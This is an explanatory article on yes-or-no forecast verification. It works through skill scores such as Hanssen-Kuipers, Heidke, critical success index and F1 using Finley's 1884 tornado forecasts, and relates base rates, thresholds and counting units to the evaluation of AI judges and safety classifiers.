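# Skill scores for yes-or-no forecasts and the setting of thresholds in AI evaluation

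## Defining the event and filling in the two-by-two table

A yes-or-no forecast predicts whether an event will happen. Storm warnings, medical tests and spam filters all take this form. Forecast verification means comparing such answers with the truth. It starts from a table of four counts, which a skill score reduces to one number measuring how much better the forecasts are than a reference, such as guessing.

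The standard example dates from 1884. That spring Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued experimental tornado forecasts, usually twice a day, for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. He published the results in July. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled them into this table:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 hits (a) | 72 false alarms (b) | 100 |
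| **No tornado forecast** | 23 misses (c) | 2,680 correct negatives (d) | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed to a "serious fallacy" in this way of scoring. Someone who answered "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time. Changing Finley's 100 tornado forecasts to "no" turns 28 hits into misses and 72 false alarms into correct negatives, which adds 44 correct forecasts. Always answering "no" scores higher than any forecaster who has more false alarms than hits.

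Yet Finley did know something about tornadoes. If he had placed his 100 tornado forecasts at random, he could have expected about two hits, but he got 28. In *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, Ebert and Milne (2022) reasonably take this as evidence of real skill. So accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, ranks a person with some knowledge below a person with none. Gilbert argued that Finley had treated the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult, when "no tornado" is nearly always right.

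Accuracy can similarly mislead people who evaluate AI systems. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges that label a chatbot's responses as violating a policy or not. Of the 1,000 responses, 8.3% were violations. The judges were 85% and 90% accurate, but a judge that labeled every response as non-violating would have been 91.7% accurate.

### The rates in the table

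Everything else in the table comes from dividing one count by another. With n for the total number of cases:

| Quantity | Formula | Finley | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (π) | (a + c) / n | 1.8% | prevalence |
| Hit rate (H) | a / (a + c) | 54.9% | recall, sensitivity, true positive rate, probability of detection |
| False alarm rate (F) | b / (b + d) | 2.6% | false positive rate |
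| Precision | a / (a + b) | 28% | positive predictive value |
| False alarm ratio | b / (a + b) | 72% | one minus precision |
| Frequency bias | (a + b) / (a + c) | 1.96 | bias |

The hit rate and the false alarm rate both take the truth as given. Among the 51 cases with a tornado, how many had a warning? Among the 2,752 without one, how many had a warning anyway? Precision runs the other way and takes the forecast as given: among the 100 warnings, how many came true? Someone who has just received a warning cares about precision. The base rate links the two directions:

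$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}$$

Finley's values give a precision of 28%, as expected. If his H and F stayed the same but tornadoes occurred in only one case in 10,000, precision would drop to about 0.2%, or one correct warning in roughly 480, although the forecaster would be no worse at telling tornado days from other days. A footnote in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses the same one-in-10,000 rate to explain why even a very accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

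The false alarm rate and the false alarm ratio are often confused because they have similar names and the same numerator. In Finley's table the rate is 2.6% and the ratio is 72%. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) reported a "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for US tornado warnings in 2003, but this was the ratio, meaning that about three in four warnings were false alarms. They corrected the error in *CORRIGENDUM* (2009), where they also surveyed the journals of the American Meteorological Society from 2001 to 2007 and found that 10 of the 26 articles using these terms departed from the accepted definitions. "Hit rate" is also ambiguous, since some authors use it for accuracy. The only reliable way to tell which measure is meant is to check the formula or, better, the four counts.

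CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, contains a less obvious example of the same confusion of directions. It states that the odds were about 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit and not a false alarm. With 28 hits and 72 false alarms, the odds were about 2.6 to 1 against a hit. The 45 is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a tornado forecast when a tornado occurred divided by the odds of a tornado forecast when none did. It measures how strongly forecasts and tornadoes are associated, not how likely a particular forecast is to come true.

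Frequency bias is the number of yes forecasts divided by the number of times the event occurred. Finley forecast tornadoes almost twice as often as observers reported them, which meteorologists call overforecasting. A value of 1 means only that the totals agree, so a forecaster could reach it with 51 warnings that were all wrong. Forecasters may overforecast on purpose because misses do more harm than false alarms. But in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, Stephenson (2000) thinks the most likely cause in Finley's case was a sparse network of observers. If so, some of the 72 false alarms were tornadoes that nobody reported.

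### From a score to a yes or no

Finley forecast only yes or no. Many forecasters and most classifiers start with a probability, or with a score that rises as the event becomes more likely. This number is then converted to a yes if it is at or above a threshold, and to a no if it is below. For example, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a judge model that rates the harmfulness of an answer at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted an answer as harmful if it was rated 0.75 or higher. Nothing about the scale requires a threshold of 0.75, and a threshold of 0.5 would have classified at least as many answers as harmful from the same ratings.

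Lowering a threshold can turn a no into a yes but never the reverse, so the numbers of hits and false alarms rise or stay the same. Since the numbers of events and non-events don't change, H and F also rise or stay the same. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect on both.

In avalanche forecasting, the nearest-neighbour method finds the past days most similar to today in snow and weather, and forecasts an avalanche if the number of them that had one is at least a threshold, k. Ebert and Milne discuss a 2004 study that varied k on Swiss and Scottish records. In the Swiss records, where avalanches occurred in 7% of cases, accuracy rose with k and was at least 90% from k = 4 onwards. All of that improvement came from extra correct negatives, while the method caught fewer and fewer avalanches. Precision never exceeded 30%, so false alarms always outnumbered hits. By Gilbert's argument,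 accuracy is highest when k is so high that the method never forecasts an avalanche.

The ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic, a term from Second World War radar work) plots H against F, with one point for each threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is too high for any case to reach and H and F are both 0, to the top right, where every case passes and both are 1. On the diagonal between those corners H equals F, so a yes is just as likely without the event as with it. A useful score produces a curve that bows away from the diagonal towards the top left, where the forecaster catches every event and raises no false alarms. The judge of Angell and colleagues has five possible ratings, so it can supply at most four points between the corners. Finley's forecasts had no adjustable threshold and supply one point, at F = 0.026 and H = 0.549.

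The whole curve shows how well the score separates events from non-events. Choosing a point on the curve depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The plot doesn't show the base rate, so a point that looks excellent can still have a precision of 0.2% when events are rare.

### Fixing the event and the unit of counting

An evaluator has to decide what counts as the event and what counts as one case before filling in the four cells. Finley's forecasts described conditions in a district as "favorable" or "unfavorable" for tornadoes, but he scored them as if they were forecasts of tornadoes. One case was one district over one forecast period, usually eight hours. A tornado forecast came true if at least one funnel cloud passed clearly within the district during that period. Five tornadoes in a district where one was forecast therefore counted as one hit, and a single tornado just over the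 boundary could produce a false alarm on one side and a miss on the other. H. A. Hazen raised objections of this sort in 1887, as Murphy recounts.

The recorded outcomes also depend on who was observing. Finley had a little over 800 reporting stations and conceded that they were too few for the territory. In May, he issued forecasts for the 16 hours from 7 a.m. and separate ones for the 8 hours from 3 p.m. The longer period contains the shorter, so it should include at least as many tornado cases, but the counts that Murphy reprints are 10 for the longer period and 14 for the shorter. Patchy reports might explain the gap, as might a day's worth of 16-hour forecasts that seems to be missing. Labels in AI evaluation are no more reliable. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77%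 of the time.

The size of the unit matters even when the labels are perfect. Ebert and Milne call this the scope problem. The larger the region a warning covers, the more common the event and the less anyone learns from the warning. A smaller region makes the warning more useful, but it also makes the event rarer and overforecasting harder to avoid. At Finley's base rate of 1.8% per district and period, a single forecast for all 18 districts would have a base rate of about 28% if tornadoes struck the districts independently. The real figure would be lower, since tornadoes tend to come on the same days. A forecaster could be right far more often with such warnings, but a farmer in any one district would have little reason to act on them.

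Scores also depend on the unit used for scoring, even when the forecaster's skill stays the same. In 1887 a critic named Curtis rescored Finley's forecasts for June 1885 by dividing the number of hits by the number of cases in which a tornado was forecast, observed or both. The ratio was 0.21 when he scored each district separately and 0.40 when he included adjacent districts in both the forecasts and the observations.

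For an AI system, the region corresponds to a stretch of use, such as one response, one conversation or one user's week. Suppose that one response in 10,000 is harmful, that a conversation contains 10 responses, and that a user has 20 conversations a week. If harmful responses occur independently, the base rate is 0.01% per response, about 0.1% per conversation and about 2% per user per week. A flag on a user is less specific than a flag on a response, because a reviewer has to search 200 responses to find any harmful one.

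Bad cases bunch together in practice, so published figures do not follow this arithmetic exactly, but they shift in the same direction. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figures were 0.15% and 0.03% for heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.15% and 0.05% for suicide risk. The two suicide-risk figures differ in definition as well as unit, because the user count required explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message count also included implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. These are features of what users write, not harmful outputs, but the choice of unit affects the rate in the same way.

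Angell and colleagues show how much the choice of unit can change the measured rate of harmful outputs. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they drew one answer per request, and 74.0% when they drew 10,000 answers per request and counted a request if at least one was harmful. The order of the models also changed. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate with single answers but reached only 63.9% with 10,000.

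The larger numbers should be read with caution because the judge's own errors accumulate in the same way, so a very low false alarm rate per answer may become a high one per request. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 10,000 and its errors are independent, then with 10,000 answers per request it would find at least one "harmful" answer in 63% of the requests that the model always handled safely.

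Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, so more than a third of days have none. The same 63% applies whenever the number of trials multiplied by the rate equals 1. In a footnote, they treat the expected number and the chance of at least one as roughly equal, which works only when the expected number is well below 1.

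Real queries also differ in their risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) assigns each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the behaviour being studied, and argues that much of the risk in deployment comes from the queries where this chance is highest. The 99th percentile of these probabilities roughly indicates the risk of the worst query among 100, and the 99.99th that of the worst among 10,000. A test on a few hundred queries may not include the riskiest ones that the model receives after release.

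Labeling in small units sometimes misses the event entirely. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look harmless alone but take on another meaning after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent, occasionally from a separate conversation. Reviewers who label such messages one at a time will count them as correct negatives, and changing the threshold will not correct that error.

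### Three uses in AI evaluation

The same table can be used for three tasks in AI evaluation. A grader, human or model, labels an AI system's outputs. The event is a property of the output, such as a policy violation, and the truth comes from a set of responses that already have trusted labels, which Collot and colleagues call a golden set. A screening classifier decides whether to let a request or an output through. The event is a request or output that is harmful under the developer's policy, and the truth comes from people who review a sample of the traffic, or from test requests written to be harmful. A capability test classifies a whole model. The event is that the model has a dangerous ability at or above a capability threshold, the level at which its developer has promised stronger safeguards. Each model is only one case, so the counts stay small, and the truth may never be known.

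## Computing the main skill scores

A skill score removes the credit that Finley earned for easy "no tornado" forecasts. It subtracts the score that someone without any knowledge could expect, then divides by the most that a forecaster could have gained over that score:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{chance score}}{\text{best possible score} - \text{chance score}}$$

Perfect forecasts score 1, forecasts no better than chance score 0, and forecasts worse than chance score below 0. Two people using this form can still get different answers, because they may disagree about what to count as the score, how a forecaster without knowledge would behave, or what the best possible forecaster would have done. The Heidke score and the Hanssen-Kuipers discriminant (HK) differ on the last of these.

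### How many hits chance would give

Gilbert worked out the chance score in his 1884 reply to Finley. Suppose a forecaster issues the same number of yes forecasts, a + b, but places them without regard to the weather. Each one lands on an event with a probability equal to the base rate, (a + c)/n. The expected number of hits is therefore

$$a_r = \frac{(a+b)(a+c)}{n}$$

For Finley this is 100 × 51 / 2,803, or 1.82. The same rule (row total times column total, divided by n) gives the other three cells:

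| Expected by chance | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 1.82 | 98.18 | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 49.18 | 2,653.82 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Ebert and Milne derive the rule more formally by treating forecasts and events as two independent random sequences. A case then has a yes forecast with probability (a + b)/n and an event with probability (a + c)/n. The probability of both is the product of the two, and multiplying that product by n gives the formula above. The formula gives averages, which need not be whole numbers. Stephenson rounds them, so his random forecasts get an HK of 0.004 when they should get exactly 0.

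Finley had 26.18 more hits than chance would give. He also had 26.18 more correct negatives, 26.18 fewer false alarms and 26.18 fewer misses. The four gaps have to be equal because the row and column totals are the same in both tables: one more hit means one fewer false alarm in the same row and one fewer miss in the same column, and hence one more correct negative. Multiplying out a − a_r gives the size of the gap in terms of the counts:

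$$a - a_r = \frac{ad - bc}{n}$$

So forecasts beat chance exactly when ad is greater than bc. For Finley's forecasts, ad − bc is 75,040 − 1,656 = 73,384, which appears in most of the scores below.

Chance is a weak baseline, and an evaluator can replace it with a stronger one. Kubo, Den and Ishii (2017), in *Verification of operational solar flare forecast*, studied 5,844 daily forecasts from Japan's space weather centre. They compared the forecasters with a rule that repeats the previous day's observation, which meteorologists call persistence. With accuracy as the score and persistence in place of chance, the forecasters scored 0.064 for flares of class M or larger, which was indistinguishable from zero, and 0.223 for the larger X-class flares alone. The persistence rule did much better than chance, so a good score against chance would have been little evidence of what the forecasters'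 judgment added. Kubo and colleagues also warn that the score's denominator can become very small when events are rare, and the score may then be large even if judgment added little.

### The Heidke score and HK

Take the number of correct forecasts as the score. Finley got 2,708 right. By chance he could have expected 1.82 + 2,653.82 = 2,655.64, and the best possible number is all 2,803. Putting these into the general form gives the Heidke score:

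$$\text{Heidke} = \frac{2{,}708 - 2{,}655.64}{2{,}803 - 2{,}655.64} = \frac{52.36}{147.36} = 0.355$$

In terms of the four counts, this is

$$\text{Heidke} = \frac{2(ad-bc)}{(a+b)(b+d)+(a+c)(c+d)}$$

Stephenson prints a Heidke skill score of 0.365 for Finley's tornado forecasts, but his own formula gives 0.355. The Heidke score is the same quantity as Cohen's kappa, which is commonly used to measure how far two human graders agree when they label the same items.

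The denominator, 147.36, is also the number of errors expected by chance (98.18 false alarms and 49.18 misses). Finley made 95 errors, or 35.5% fewer. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* calls this a 36% improvement in accuracy compared with chance, which is misleading because accuracy rose only from 94.7% to 96.6%.

HK has the same numerator as the Heidke score and a different denominator. Ebert and Milne get to it by asking how many of a *perfect* forecaster's successes would be due to chance. A perfect forecaster would have issued 51 tornado forecasts, not 100. Someone who placed 51 yes forecasts and 2,752 no forecasts at random could expect (51² + 2,752²)/2,803 = 2,702.86 correct answers, so perfect forecasts beat chance by 100.14. Finley's forecasts beat chance by 52.36:

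$$\text{HK} = \frac{2{,}708 - 2{,}655.64}{2{,}803 - 2{,}702.86} = \frac{52.36}{100.14} = 0.523$$

With counts in place of numbers, the formula simplifies to the hit rate minus the false alarm rate:

$$\text{HK} = \frac{2(ad-bc)/n}{2(a+c)(b+d)/n} = \frac{ad-bc}{(a+c)(b+d)} = \frac{a}{a+c} - \frac{b}{b+d} = H - F$$

The two scores therefore differ only in which forecasts they use for the chance correction in the denominator. Heidke uses the forecasts actually issued, and HK uses perfect ones. Both use the actual forecasts in the numerator. DTC's *Binary Categorical Skill Scores*, a training page for weather verification software, describes HK as relative to a random forecast that is "constrained to be unbiased", meaning one with as many yes forecasts as there were events. This is true only of the denominator. If the numerator used the same random forecast, Finley's forecasts would score 5.14/100.14,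 or 0.051.

HK and the Heidke score are equal when there are as many false alarms as misses, because the number of yes forecasts then equals the number of events. Ebert and Milne prove that, if events make up less than half of the cases and the forecasts beat chance, HK is higher than the Heidke score exactly when false alarms outnumber misses. Finley's HK is much higher than his Heidke score because he had 72 false alarms and only 23 misses.

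Ebert and Milne also object that Heidke's denominator is inconsistent. It treats getting all 2,803 cases right as the best possible result, but it calculates chance from 100 tornado forecasts. With only 51 tornadoes, a forecaster who issues 100 tornado forecasts can get at most 2,754 cases right, with 51 hits and 49 false alarms. Using 2,754 as the best possible score gives 52.36/98.36 = 0.532, a measure that criminologists call relative improvement over chance. This measure is consistent, but it gives a 1 to the forecaster with 49 false alarms, because anyone who makes no errors of one kind gets a 1. The objection to Heidke applies if the score is supposed to be the share of the possible improvement that a forecaster achieved, but Ebert and Milne do not object to reading it as the reduction in errors compared with chance.

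### Other routes to HK, and its many names

The logician C. S. Peirce proposed HK before this derivation existed, in a short paper in *Science*, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. It appeared in November 1884, four months after Finley published his results. According to Murphy, Peirce began by assuming that two forecasting methods are equally good if they produce the same four counts in the long run. He then replaced the real forecaster with an imaginary mixture, in which an infallible forecaster answers a fraction i of the time and a random guesser answers the rest.

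Let r be the probability that the guesser says yes. When an event occurs, the mixture says yes if the infallible forecaster answers, or if the guesser answers and happens to say yes. When no event occurs, only the guesser can say yes:

$$H = i + (1-i)r \qquad\qquad F = (1-i)r$$

Subtracting F from H leaves i, so HK is the fraction of answers that came from the infallible forecaster. Finley's four counts match what would be expected if an infallible forecaster had given 52.3% of the answers and a guesser who said "tornado" 5.5% of the time had given the rest. This does not mean that Finley was certain about half of his cases.

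Other people later found the same formula in other fields, or gave it a new name:

- In 1950 W. J. Youden proposed an index for rating medical tests, now called Youden's J. He defined it as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Sensitivity is H and specificity is 1 − F, so J is H − F.
- In 1965 A. W. Hanssen and W. J. A. Kuipers introduced it again in weather forecasting. The names "Hanssen-Kuipers discriminant" and "Kuipers skill score" come from their work.
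- Researchers in information retrieval, who study how well search systems find relevant documents, argued for "recall minus fallout" in the late 1960s. Fallout is their term for the false alarm rate.
- In 1987 J. A. Flueck called it the "true skill statistic", a name that is still common.

The score is calculated the same way under all its names, but Stephenson prefers "Peirce skill score" out of respect for the original discovery, as do Ebert and Milne, and Kubo and colleagues.

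Machine learning papers often report balanced accuracy, which contains the same information. It is the average of the share of events classified correctly, H, and the share of non-events classified correctly, 1 − F. Doubling it and subtracting one gives HK:

$$2 \times \frac{H + (1-F)}{2} - 1 = H - F = \text{HK}$$

HK equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so both measures rank any two classifiers in the same order. Finley's balanced accuracy is 0.761, which gives an HK of 0.523 after allowing for rounding. Ordinary accuracy is πH + (1 − π)(1 − F), where π is the base rate. (Kubo and colleagues mistakenly print the last factor as F instead of 1 − F, which would give Finley an accuracy of 3.6%.) Balanced accuracy is the value of this formula when π is one half, so it is the accuracy that the same H and F would produce if events and non-events were equally common. Always answering "no"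 gets 0.5, and so does guessing at random. HK therefore fits the general form with a single chance score of 0.5, since it equals (balanced accuracy − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5).

### Scores that concentrate on the event

Gilbert's first proposal was to ignore the correct negatives. This gives the critical success index, also called the threat score or the Jaccard coefficient, which is the ratio that Curtis later used to rescore Finley's 1885 forecasts:

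$$\text{CSI} = \frac{a}{a+b+c} = \frac{28}{123} = 0.228$$

The index is helpful when nobody can count the correct negatives. Someone searching a long transcript for harmful passages, for example, can count the passages found, missed and wrongly marked, but there is no obvious number of passages rightly left alone.

Gilbert himself thought the ratio fell "far short of a just measure", because it depends on how common the event is. He showed this by scoring the same forecasts with "no tornado" as the event, which raised the ratio from 0.228 to 0.966.

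F1, the usual score in information retrieval and language processing, is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate. It differs from the critical success index only in counting hits twice:

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c} = \frac{56}{151} = 0.371$$

F1 equals 2 × CSI/(1 + CSI), so the two scores always rank forecasters in the same order, and reporting both adds no information. The more general F-beta score multiplies the misses by β² and the hits by 1 + β², so a β above 1 gives misses more weight than false alarms.

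Gilbert's second proposal was to take the hits expected by chance out of the critical success index. This is Gilbert's score, or the equitable threat score:

$$\text{Gilbert} = \frac{a-a_r}{a+b+c-a_r} = \frac{26.18}{121.18} = 0.216$$

Gilbert's score fits the general form if the score is the number of hits and the best possible score is a + b + c. Correcting for chance makes little difference here because Finley could have expected fewer than two hits by luck. Correct negatives affect Gilbert's score because they are part of n, which changes a_r, although DTC states that they do not influence it. If Finley had made only 100 correct negatives, with his other counts unchanged, he could have expected 22.9 hits by chance. Gilbert's score would have dropped to 0.051, while the critical success index would still have been 0.228.

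Gilbert's score equals Heidke/(2 − Heidke), just as the critical success index equals F1/(2 − F1), so Gilbert's and Heidke's scores also give the same ranking. Heidke's score cannot go below −1, so Gilbert's cannot go below −1/3, although DTC gives the range of Gilbert's score as −1 to 1.

Kubo and colleagues and the DTC and CAWCR pages use "Gilbert skill score" for the chance-corrected version (0.216), but Stephenson uses it for the uncorrected one (0.228).

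### Scores that include the forecast's point of view

Clayton's score, from the 1920s, swaps the roles of forecasts and observations in HK. It is the share of yes forecasts followed by the event, minus the share of no forecasts followed by the event:

$$\text{Clayton} = \frac{a}{a+b} - \frac{c}{c+d} = \frac{ad-bc}{(a+b)(c+d)} = 0.280 - 0.009 = 0.271$$

A tornado followed 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts and 0.9% of his other forecasts, and Clayton's score is the difference between these two rates. (Stephenson gives 0.272, but the unrounded value is 0.27149.) M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician who joined the debate in late 1884, reversed Peirce's argument by replacing the infallible forecaster with a djinn who makes the weather fit some of the forecasts and leaves the rest of the weather to chance. The same algebra shows that the fraction of forecasts the djinn fulfilled equals Clayton's score.

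The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between forecasts and outcomes when yes counts as 1 and no as 0:

$$\text{Matthews} = \frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = 0.377$$

Multiplying HK by Clayton's score shows how the three are connected:

$$\text{HK} \times \text{Clayton} = \frac{(ad-bc)^2}{(a+c)(b+d)(a+b)(c+d)} = \text{Matthews}^2$$

When forecasts beat chance, all three scores are positive, and Matthews is the geometric mean of the other two, which is the square root of their product. For Finley's forecasts, it is √(0.523 × 0.271). When forecasts are worse than chance, Matthews is minus the square root. Doolittle proposed using the product itself, which is 0.142 for Finley. Murphy points out that this version gives a perfect 1 to a forecaster who is wrong every time, because squaring removes the minus sign.

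The odds ratio divides the odds of a yes forecast with the event, 1.217 for Finley, by the odds without it, 0.027. In terms of the four counts, this is ad/bc:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{H/(1-H)}{F/(1-F)} = \frac{ad}{bc} = \frac{75{,}040}{1{,}656} = 45.3$$

It is 1 for forecasts no better than chance and has no upper limit. The odds ratio skill score converts it to a scale from −1 to 1:

$$\text{odds ratio skill score} = \frac{ad-bc}{ad+bc} = \frac{73{,}384}{76{,}696} = 0.957$$

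The statistician G. U. Yule proposed the odds ratio skill score as a measure of association in 1900, and Stephenson introduced it to weather forecasting a century later. Imperfect forecasts can still score 1. If a forecaster issued a single tornado warning that came true and missed the other 50 tornadoes, bc would be zero, so the score would be 1, while HK would be 0.02.

### Why the same forecasts score from 0.2 to 0.96

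Here are all the scores on Finley's table:

| Score | Formula | Finley | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| HK | a/(a + c) − b/(b + d) | 0.523 | Saying yes more often when the event occurs than when it does not |
| Heidke | 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)] | 0.355 | Making fewer errors than chance |
| Critical success index | a / (a + b + c) | 0.228 | Having many hits relative to errors, whatever the correct negatives |
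| Gilbert (equitable threat score) | (a − a_r) / (a + b + c − a_r) | 0.216 | Having more hits than chance, relative to errors |
| Clayton | a/(a + b) − c/(c + d) | 0.271 | Events following yes forecasts more often than no forecasts |
| F1 | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 0.371 | Combining high precision with a high hit rate |
| Matthews | (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] | 0.377 | Correlation between forecasts and outcomes |
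| Odds ratio | ad / bc | 45.3 | Strong association, on a scale where chance is 1 |
| Odds ratio skill score | (ad − bc) / (ad + bc) | 0.957 | The same association, on a scale where chance is 0 |

Six of these scores can be written with the same numerator, 73,384. Their denominators are 76,696 for the odds ratio skill score, 140,352 for HK, 194,775 for Matthews, 206,527 for Heidke, 270,300 for Clayton and 339,669 for Gilbert. The scores range from 0.957 down to 0.216 only because their denominators differ.

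The scores differ in how much each kind of error lowers them. HK equals 1 minus the share of events missed minus the false alarm rate. Finley's 23 misses are divided by 51 tornadoes and lower his score by 0.451, while his 72 false alarms are divided by 2,752 cases without a tornado and lower it by only 0.026. Clayton's score divides the same false alarms by Finley's 100 tornado forecasts, so they lower it by 0.72, while the misses lower it by less than 0.01. The critical success index divides the 28 hits by the sum of the hits and the 95 errors, and leaves out the 2,680 correct negatives. In the odds ratio, the correct negatives multiply the hits, which makes ad much larger than bc and brings the odds ratio skill score close to 1.

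Two imaginary improvements make the difference clearer. Suppose that Finley had turned 36 of his false alarms into correct negatives, or that he had instead turned 12 of his misses into hits:

| | HK | Clayton | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's actual forecasts | 0.523 | 0.271 | 0.228 |
| 36 fewer false alarms | 0.536 | 0.429 | 0.322 |
| 12 fewer misses | 0.758 | 0.353 | 0.325 |

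Removing the false alarms barely changes HK but raises Clayton's score by more than half. Catching 12 more tornadoes raises HK much more than removing the false alarms does, but raises Clayton's score less. The critical success index is almost the same after either change.

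## Choosing a score: chance, base rates, hedging and rare events

Since the scores disagree about which forecaster is better, someone who is free to choose a score can choose a flattering one. To guard against this, researchers test the scores themselves against properties that a good score should have, which Murphy called metaverification, as Jolliffe recalls in *Playing the score*. Five properties matter for the scores above:

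- All random forecasts, and all forecasts that never change, get the same score on average. This is called equitability.
- The score depends only on H and F, so the base rate does not appear in its formula.
- The score stays the same if "tornado" and "no tornado" swap roles.
- Forecasters cannot raise the score by issuing forecasts that they do not believe, which is called hedging.
- Only forecasts without any errors get the top score.

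### Giving every guesser the same score

L. S. Gandin and Murphy defined equitability in 1992. Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010), in *Equitability revisited*, break the definition into two requirements:

1. Everyone who answers at random has the same expected score, however often they say yes. This includes people who always give the same answer.
2. The score is a weighted sum of the four counts. The weights may depend on the base rate but on nothing else in the table.

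A score that fails requirement 1 can rank an unskilled forecaster above a skilled one. Suppose that half of all cases are events, and that a forecaster has a hit rate of 0.5 and a false alarm rate of 0.1. This forecaster has some skill (HK is 0.4) and an F1 of 0.625, but someone who says yes to every case has an F1 of 0.667. Hogan and colleagues argue more generally that if two random forecasters have different expected scores, a skilled forecaster can score between them.

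HK meets requirement 1 exactly. Someone who says yes at random with probability q will, on average, say yes to a share q of both the events and the non-events, so their expected HK is q − q = 0, however few cases there are.

Gilbert's score does not meet this requirement, although it is also called the equitable threat score. Suppose two of four cases are events, and two yes forecasts are placed at random. Of the six equally likely placements, one gets both events and scores 1, four get one event and score 0, and one gets neither and scores −1/3. The average is 1/9, above zero because the best score is further from zero than the worst. Hogan and colleagues found that the average is always positive and drops below 0.01 only with more than about 30 cases. They call such scores "asymptotically equitable", meaning that guessers get the same score only when the sample is very large.

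The odds ratio skill score needs a much larger sample when events are rare. With 1,000 cases and a base rate of 2%, Hogan and colleagues put the expected score of a random forecaster without frequency bias at about −0.5. Such a forecaster says yes 20 times at random, and with 20 events this produces only 0.4 hits on average. About two times in three there are no hits, and the score is then −1. The expected score comes within 0.01 of zero only above 25,000 cases. Stephenson had described the score as equitable in 2000, and he coauthored the paper that corrected this ten years later.

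Gandin and Murphy proved that HK, or a linear function of it, is the only score that meets both requirements. This argument for HK depends on requirement 2, which Hogan and colleagues find hard to justify. A weighted sum does have the advantage that turning one miss and one false alarm into correct answers raises the score by the same amount whether the forecaster was nearly perfect or nearly random. But guessers can get equal scores without a weighted sum, so Hogan and colleagues drop requirement 2. Other scores then also qualify as equitable, including Heidke's, because its denominator is fixed once the number of yes forecasts is known and random forecasts make its numerator zero on average.

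### Base rates and swapped labels

*An extension of WeatherBench 2 to binary hydroclimatic forecasts* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares AI weather models with conventional ones on forecasts of extreme rain and heat. It sorts 17 scores into eight that depend on the base rate and nine that do not. The nine include HK and the odds ratio skill score, because both are calculated from H and F alone.

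The next table keeps Finley's H and F (0.549 and 0.026) and changes only how common tornadoes are:

| Base rate | 50% | 10% | 1.8% (actual) | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HK | 0.523 | 0.523 | 0.523 | 0.523 |
| Odds ratio skill score | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Heidke | 0.523 | 0.578 | 0.355 | 0.038 |
| F1 | 0.697 | 0.615 | 0.371 | 0.040 |
| Critical success index | 0.535 | 0.444 | 0.228 | 0.020 |
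| Clayton | 0.638 | 0.651 | 0.271 | 0.020 |
| Precision | 0.955 | 0.700 | 0.280 | 0.021 |

F1 drops from 0.70 to 0.04 even though the forecaster distinguishes tornado days from other days equally well in every column. Comparing F1 across two datasets with different base rates therefore mostly compares the base rates. HK, by contrast, stays at 0.523 even though the share of warnings that come true falls from 95% to 2%, a change that matters to anyone who has to act on the warnings.

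Swapping the labels means treating "no tornado" as the event, so that hits trade places with correct negatives and false alarms with misses. Accuracy, HK, Heidke, Gilbert, Clayton, Matthews and the odds ratio stay the same. The critical success index, F1 and the ratio H/F change. For Finley's forecasts, Stephenson calculates H/F as 20.99 with "tornado" as the event and 2.16 with "no tornado".

Stephenson wants skill scores to pass this test because he thinks skill is the overall agreement between forecasts and observations, and should not depend on which outcome a user cares about. The test seems less important when the choice of event is obvious, as in tornado forecasting, where users want warnings of tornadoes.

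### Hedging

Hedging usually means giving a forecast that differs from one's belief to get a better score. This definition is hard to apply to yes-or-no forecasts. Jolliffe argues, as Hogan and colleagues report, that forecasters nearly always think in probabilities, so every flat yes or no already differs from what they believe. Hogan and colleagues therefore ask more narrowly whether forecasters can improve their scores by changing some of their answers at random.

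Finley issued 100 tornado forecasts, and 51 tornadoes occurred. Stephenson supposes that Finley had withdrawn 49% of these forecasts at random, so that the number of forecasts matched the number of tornadoes. Finley could then have expected about 14 hits, 37 false alarms, 37 misses and 2,715 correct negatives.

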